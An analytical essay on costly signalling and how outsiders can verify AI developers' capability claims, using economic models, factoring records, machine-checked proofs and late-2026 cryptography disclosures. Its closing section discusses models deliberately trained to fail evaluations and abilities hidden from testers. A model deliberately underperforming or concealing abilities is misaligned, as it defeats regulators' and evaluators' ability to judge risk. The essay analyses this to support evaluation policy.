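The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but lets developers run the evaluations themselves. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed it.

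Under all of these, the developer can still choose who examines its model. The AI Act makes an exception in Article 92. If the developer supplies insufficient information, or if there is reason to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission can demand access and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it.

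## Which claims about AI capability are costly to fake?

Few outsiders can demand access to a developer's models, so most people have to judge claims about AI by what developers publish and do. A claim is more credible if it comes with a costly signal, an action that would be much harder for a developer without the claimed capability.

### A diploma that teaches nothing

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get y* units if 2 − y* is less than 1,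 and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and hiring confirms the employers' belief that workers who meet it are more productive.

A requirement of 1.9 gives employers no more information than one of 1.1, but it costs the productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. A requirement can even leave all the workers worse off. If the two groups are equally large and employers can't tell them apart, employers pay everyone 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1 and the others get 1.25 after the cost of studying.

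Spence's critical assumption was that a signal costs less for people with more ability, and the signal works only if this is true. He noted that it can hold for one ability but not another, so a signal that is informative for one job may be useless for a different one. He also set reputation aside because people look for work too rarely to build one. AI developers, by contrast, are few and often announce new models, so even a plain statement can damage their reputation later if somebody can expose it as false.

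The same arithmetic applies to AI labs. Suppose customers will pay a lab 6 more if it makes a certain demonstration, which costs a capable lab 2 and an incapable lab 10. Only the capable lab makes it, because it gains 4 while the incapable lab would lose 4. If the incapable lab's cost falls to 5, it would gain 1, so both labs make the demonstration and customers can't use it to tell them apart.

Customers would presumably notice and start to pay less. If half of all labs are capable, and customers pay 6 times the probability that a lab making the demonstration is capable, incapable labs will fake it about one time in five. That lowers the payment to 5, at which point faking gains them nothing. The demonstration still raises the probability that a lab is capable from 50% to 83%. If faking costs less than 3, every incapable lab does it, and the probability stays at 50%.

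A demonstration distinguishes a capable lab from an incapable one only if it costs the capable lab less than customers will pay and the incapable lab more. Suppose customers pay 6 to a lab that makes the demonstration. If it costs the capable lab 5.5 and the incapable lab 5.8, both make it, and if it costs them 8 and 9, neither does. If it costs them 0 and 10, only the capable lab makes it, so the signal works even though that lab spends nothing. Higher payments can ruin this signal, because if customers pay 12, the incapable lab will also spend the 10.

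AI has made some signals easier to fake. A tailored job application used to show effort and some skill. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes how applications improved once workers used language models to write them, but largely stopped reflecting the workers' skill. The experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* point to a milder effect. Access to ChatGPT made employers and startup investors 4–9% less accurate in judging candidates, but more accurate for candidates from non-English-speaking countries. A polished program or research paper is likewise weak evidence that a lab has built a strong model, since the lab could have produced it with a rival's model.

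### Does a signal have to be wasteful?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it makes survival harder. He extended this into the handicap principle, which holds that signals must be costly, and even wasteful, to be reliable. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he thought proved Zahavi right, and most biologists accepted the principle.

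Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen and his readers misinterpreted his model. Males stay honest in the model because a poor-quality male loses more than a good one from the same increase in display. Each male invests as much as is worthwhile for him, and waste plays no role. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general conditions for honest signalling and found that an honest signal need not harm the sender and can even benefit it.

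Cheating, rather than honest signalling, has to harm the signaller, as *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) also stresses. Penn and Számadó describe Magnus Enquist's model, in which two animals compete for food and each first gives one of two effortless signals. A weak animal that gives the strong animals' signal will scare off other weak ones, but it will sometimes have to fight a strong one. If the likely injuries outweigh the extra food, weak animals don't bluff, so the signals stay honest even though they take no effort.

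### What talk alone can convey

Most of what labs say about their models is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can credibly report only which part of a range the truth lies in. The further their interests diverge, the coarser the report has to be.

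For example, suppose a model's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and its developer wants customers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. The most informative credible statements are then "below 30" and "above 30", which customers take to mean about 15 and about 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 wants them to believe 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Every other developer does better with the true statement. Customers can't believe anything more precise, because developers would exaggerate. If the developer wanted to add only 2 points, five ranges would be credible. If it wanted to add 25 or more, no informative statement would be credible.

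A developer that wants the highest possible estimate, whatever the truth, can't say anything credible, since it would always choose the most flattering statement. At the other extreme, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* explains, a sender and a receiver with the same interests can communicate everything.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie. When developers can prove their scores, silence suggests a low one. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proof is free, customers will at first assume that a silent developer scores about 50. Every developer above 50 then discloses. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument fails if a developer may have another good reason to say nothing, such as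 security.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

Scholars of international relations use signalling theory mainly to ask whether a government means what it promises or threatens. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four resulting types to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table adds a version of each type that would also be evidence of capability.

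| Type | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Version that bears on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test models | Refunds for customers if the model fails |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Investment in testing facilities | A demonstration that is much harder for a weak lab |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | Keeping a model open to public testing |
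| Reducible costs | Now, with a chance to recover the money | Investment in more interpretable models | A deposit that the lab gets back if its model passes a test |

CSET's examples are mostly about intentions. A weak lab can promise to test its models as easily as a strong one can, and a testing facility costs both the same to build. Neither action shows which lab is more capable, though both may show which labs care about safety. Spending on data centres shows that a company has money and optimistic investors, but a rich company with a poor model could spend as much.

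Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each type. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments didn't test whether people were right to believe the signals, and Quek was studying international politics.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some problems are very hard to solve but easy to check, so a false claim to have solved one is easy to expose. The RSA challenge numbers are the simplest example. Each is the product of two large primes, and RSA Laboratories, the company that published the numbers, kept no copy of the primes. Finding them takes an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can quickly check a claimed answer by multiplication. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that two people using AI coding agents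 broke the public record in quick succession in September 2026. The second number has 896 bits, or 270 digits.

Somebody else has to choose the number. Anyone can multiply two large primes, publish the product and later pretend to have factored it.

The factors also don't show how much of the work the AI did. In both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. The records prove that somebody factored the numbers. They are also good evidence that agents can help with difficult engineering, but weak evidence of mathematical invention, because a lab with good programmers and enough hardware might have done the same.

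Machine-checked proofs are better evidence of invention. In a proof language such as Lean, a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unlike the answers to First Proof, the argument doesn't need a specialist to judge it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that in October 2026 the company published a Lean version of its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

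People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question. If a definition contains a mistake, such as conditions that nothing can satisfy, the theorem may be trivially true. They also have to check that the author hasn't added an extra axiom. But these checks usually mean reading a few pages of definitions rather than a long, unfamiliar proof.

A famous open problem also rules out the easiest kinds of faking. If nobody had an answer, the model can't have memorised it, and the lab couldn't have looked it up or bought it from the usual experts. The lab could still take credit for a proof that came from a mathematician on its staff or from a rival's model, because a correct proof file shows that the theorem is true but not who or what proved it.

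### A discovery with the evidence withheld

Two claims about AI and cryptography appeared within a week in late 2026, but only one came with its evidence. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers could read the work and said the attack wasn't practical.

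Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The advisory, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), referred to AI companies' recent discoveries about systems in current use but didn't describe them. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

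The companies didn't name the affected algorithms either. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that outsiders don't know whether the findings break any standard or only weaken some of the assumptions behind one. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, readers learned only that the truth lay somewhere in a wide range, though here the companies were vague mainly for security reasons. Some people online feared that the financial system was days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, and cybersecurity stocks soared.

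The claim had a lot of official support. American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

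But there were probably fewer independent checks than endorsements. Whitehouse's agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner, and he referred questions about its origin to the NSA. If the NSA had misjudged the work, some of the other endorsers might have repeated its mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the eight companies. The NSA already wanted a faster transition because of the threat from quantum computers, so it had less to lose by endorsing a weak finding than if the finding had conflicted with its plans.

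The companies' own plans are a more useful signal. Both had planned to transition their systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and makes less sense for a company that knows its discovery is trivial. However, the transition also protects them against quantum computers, and outsiders can't yet tell whether they will complete it on time.

The discovery is probably real, since otherwise two rival companies and at least two governments would all have to be mistaken or dishonest. But a forecaster can learn very little from it about the models' capabilities, because nobody outside those organizations knows how serious the weaknesses are or how hard they were to find.

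The companies might have been able to prove more without revealing their methods. If a weakness lets them break a code, they could solve a challenge set by an outsider and publish only the answer, as with the RSA numbers. But even a major mathematical advance may produce an attack that is too slow to demonstrate. An attack that reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^100 is about 270 million times faster, yet a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would still need some 40,000 years to run it. The companies could then convince others only by showing them the written argument. If they published a hash commitment to it, they could prove later that they already had the argument in December 2026, but nobody else could check whether it was right until they revealed it.

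### Releases, paid work and bets

Releasing a model lets anyone test its developer's claims about it. This carries little risk if the claims are true but can embarrass the developer if they aren't, so release is a strong signal. The signal covers only the version that people can use, as the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3 showed. A lab may also hold back a strong model because it is dangerous or expensive to run, so not releasing a model isn't good evidence that it is weak.

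Paid work shows that customers find a model useful for something, but revenue also depends on price and marketing. Payment by results is more informative because the deal depends on quality that the buyer can observe afterwards. Spence, in later work that Quek describes, called such deals contingent contracts. If a task pays $100 when the customer accepts the result and each attempt costs $20 in computing, a model that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average of $40 per task, while one that succeeds 10% of the time loses $10. However, a lab that raises billions could lose $10 on each of a million tasks and treat the $10 million as advertising.

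A lab can choose how much a false claim would cost it by betting on the claim. Suppose that being believed by customers is again worth 6 to the lab, and that it bets on its model solving a task chosen by an outsider. It wins 1 if the model succeeds and pays 15 if it fails. A lab whose model succeeds 95% of the time expects to gain 0.2 from the bet. One whose model succeeds half the time expects to lose 7, which is more than the 6 it could gain even if customers still believed it after a loss. As in Enquist's model, the honest party doesn't have to give anything up to be credible. The stake has to be large compared with what the lab gains by looking capable, so a million-dollar bet would be too small to make a claim credible if the company were seeking billions from investors.

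### What one success leaves open

A verified success may still be a rare accident. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each open problem and its developer tries 1,000 of them, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. The published proof will look just as good as one from a model that solves half the problems it attempts. Readers need to know how many attempts failed, and they could trust that number more if developers published the list of problems before starting.

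A proof file or a pair of prime factors doesn't show how much the computing cost or how much people helped. A proof that took $10 million of computing is as correct as one that took $100, but it is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer can expect. People may also have chosen a promising problem, suggested the approach or discarded bad drafts, as OpenAI's staff did in some of their work on First Proof.

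The strongest signals are also available only for skills whose results are easy to check. Nobody can quickly verify that a model has managed a project well or given sound legal advice. A series of proved theorems is poor evidence about such work, because a signal can distinguish between labs on one ability but not on another. If developers concentrate on results they can prove to outsiders, the gap between checkable and uncheckable skills may widen.

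For some decisions, one success is enough evidence to act on. A bank that relies on a code needs to replace it once anyone has a practical attack on it, even if the model that found the attack failed a thousand times first.

### Why weakness is hard to prove

A developer can prove that its model can do something by having the model do it. No demonstration can prove inability, because a claim of inability covers every instruction, tool, budget and round of further training that anyone might try. A model may fail a test because it is weak, because the testers don't know how to get the best out of it, or because the developer wants it to fail.

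In Spence's terms, a signal of weakness is credible only if it costs a strong lab more than a weak one. But a strong lab can fail a test at the same cost as a weak one, for example by training its model to give wrong answers. Any reward for looking weak, such as avoiding the AI Act's obligations for high-impact models, is then enough to make both labs fail. Running more tests mainly guards against bad luck. A model that tries its best and succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has only a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, but 300 failures by a model that its developer trained to fail are no evidence that it lacks the ability.

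A developer's silence doesn't help a regulator either. Developers with good scores disclose them because customers will otherwise think less of their models, but a developer whose model is truly weak can't prove it, so the regulator can't treat its silence as suspicious. A bet would be worse than useless, because a developer that bets on its own model's failure can make the model fail.

The joint statement on cryptography contained claims of both kinds. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the weaknesses to prove that their models had found them. Their assurance that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat is harder to support. Full publication would show that the methods found so far are too slow to do immediate harm, but it couldn't rule out that someone has a faster one, and it would help attackers look for one.

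A few actions cost a strong lab more than a weak one. One is staying out of a profitable market, since a lab with a better product gives up more profit, though it could still use the model in secret. Another is offering a reward to anyone who gets the model to do what the developer says it can't. If outsiders would have a 30% chance of uncovering a hidden ability, a reward of 100 costs a dishonest developer 30 on average and an honest one nothing. The reward deters concealment if concealment is worth less than 30 to the developer. But outsiders may need to retrain the model to have a realistic chance, and the developer decides whether to let them. A regulator that suspects a developer of understating its model's abilities will therefore learn more by testing the model itself, as Article 92 of the AI Act allows, than from any signal the developer chooses to send.
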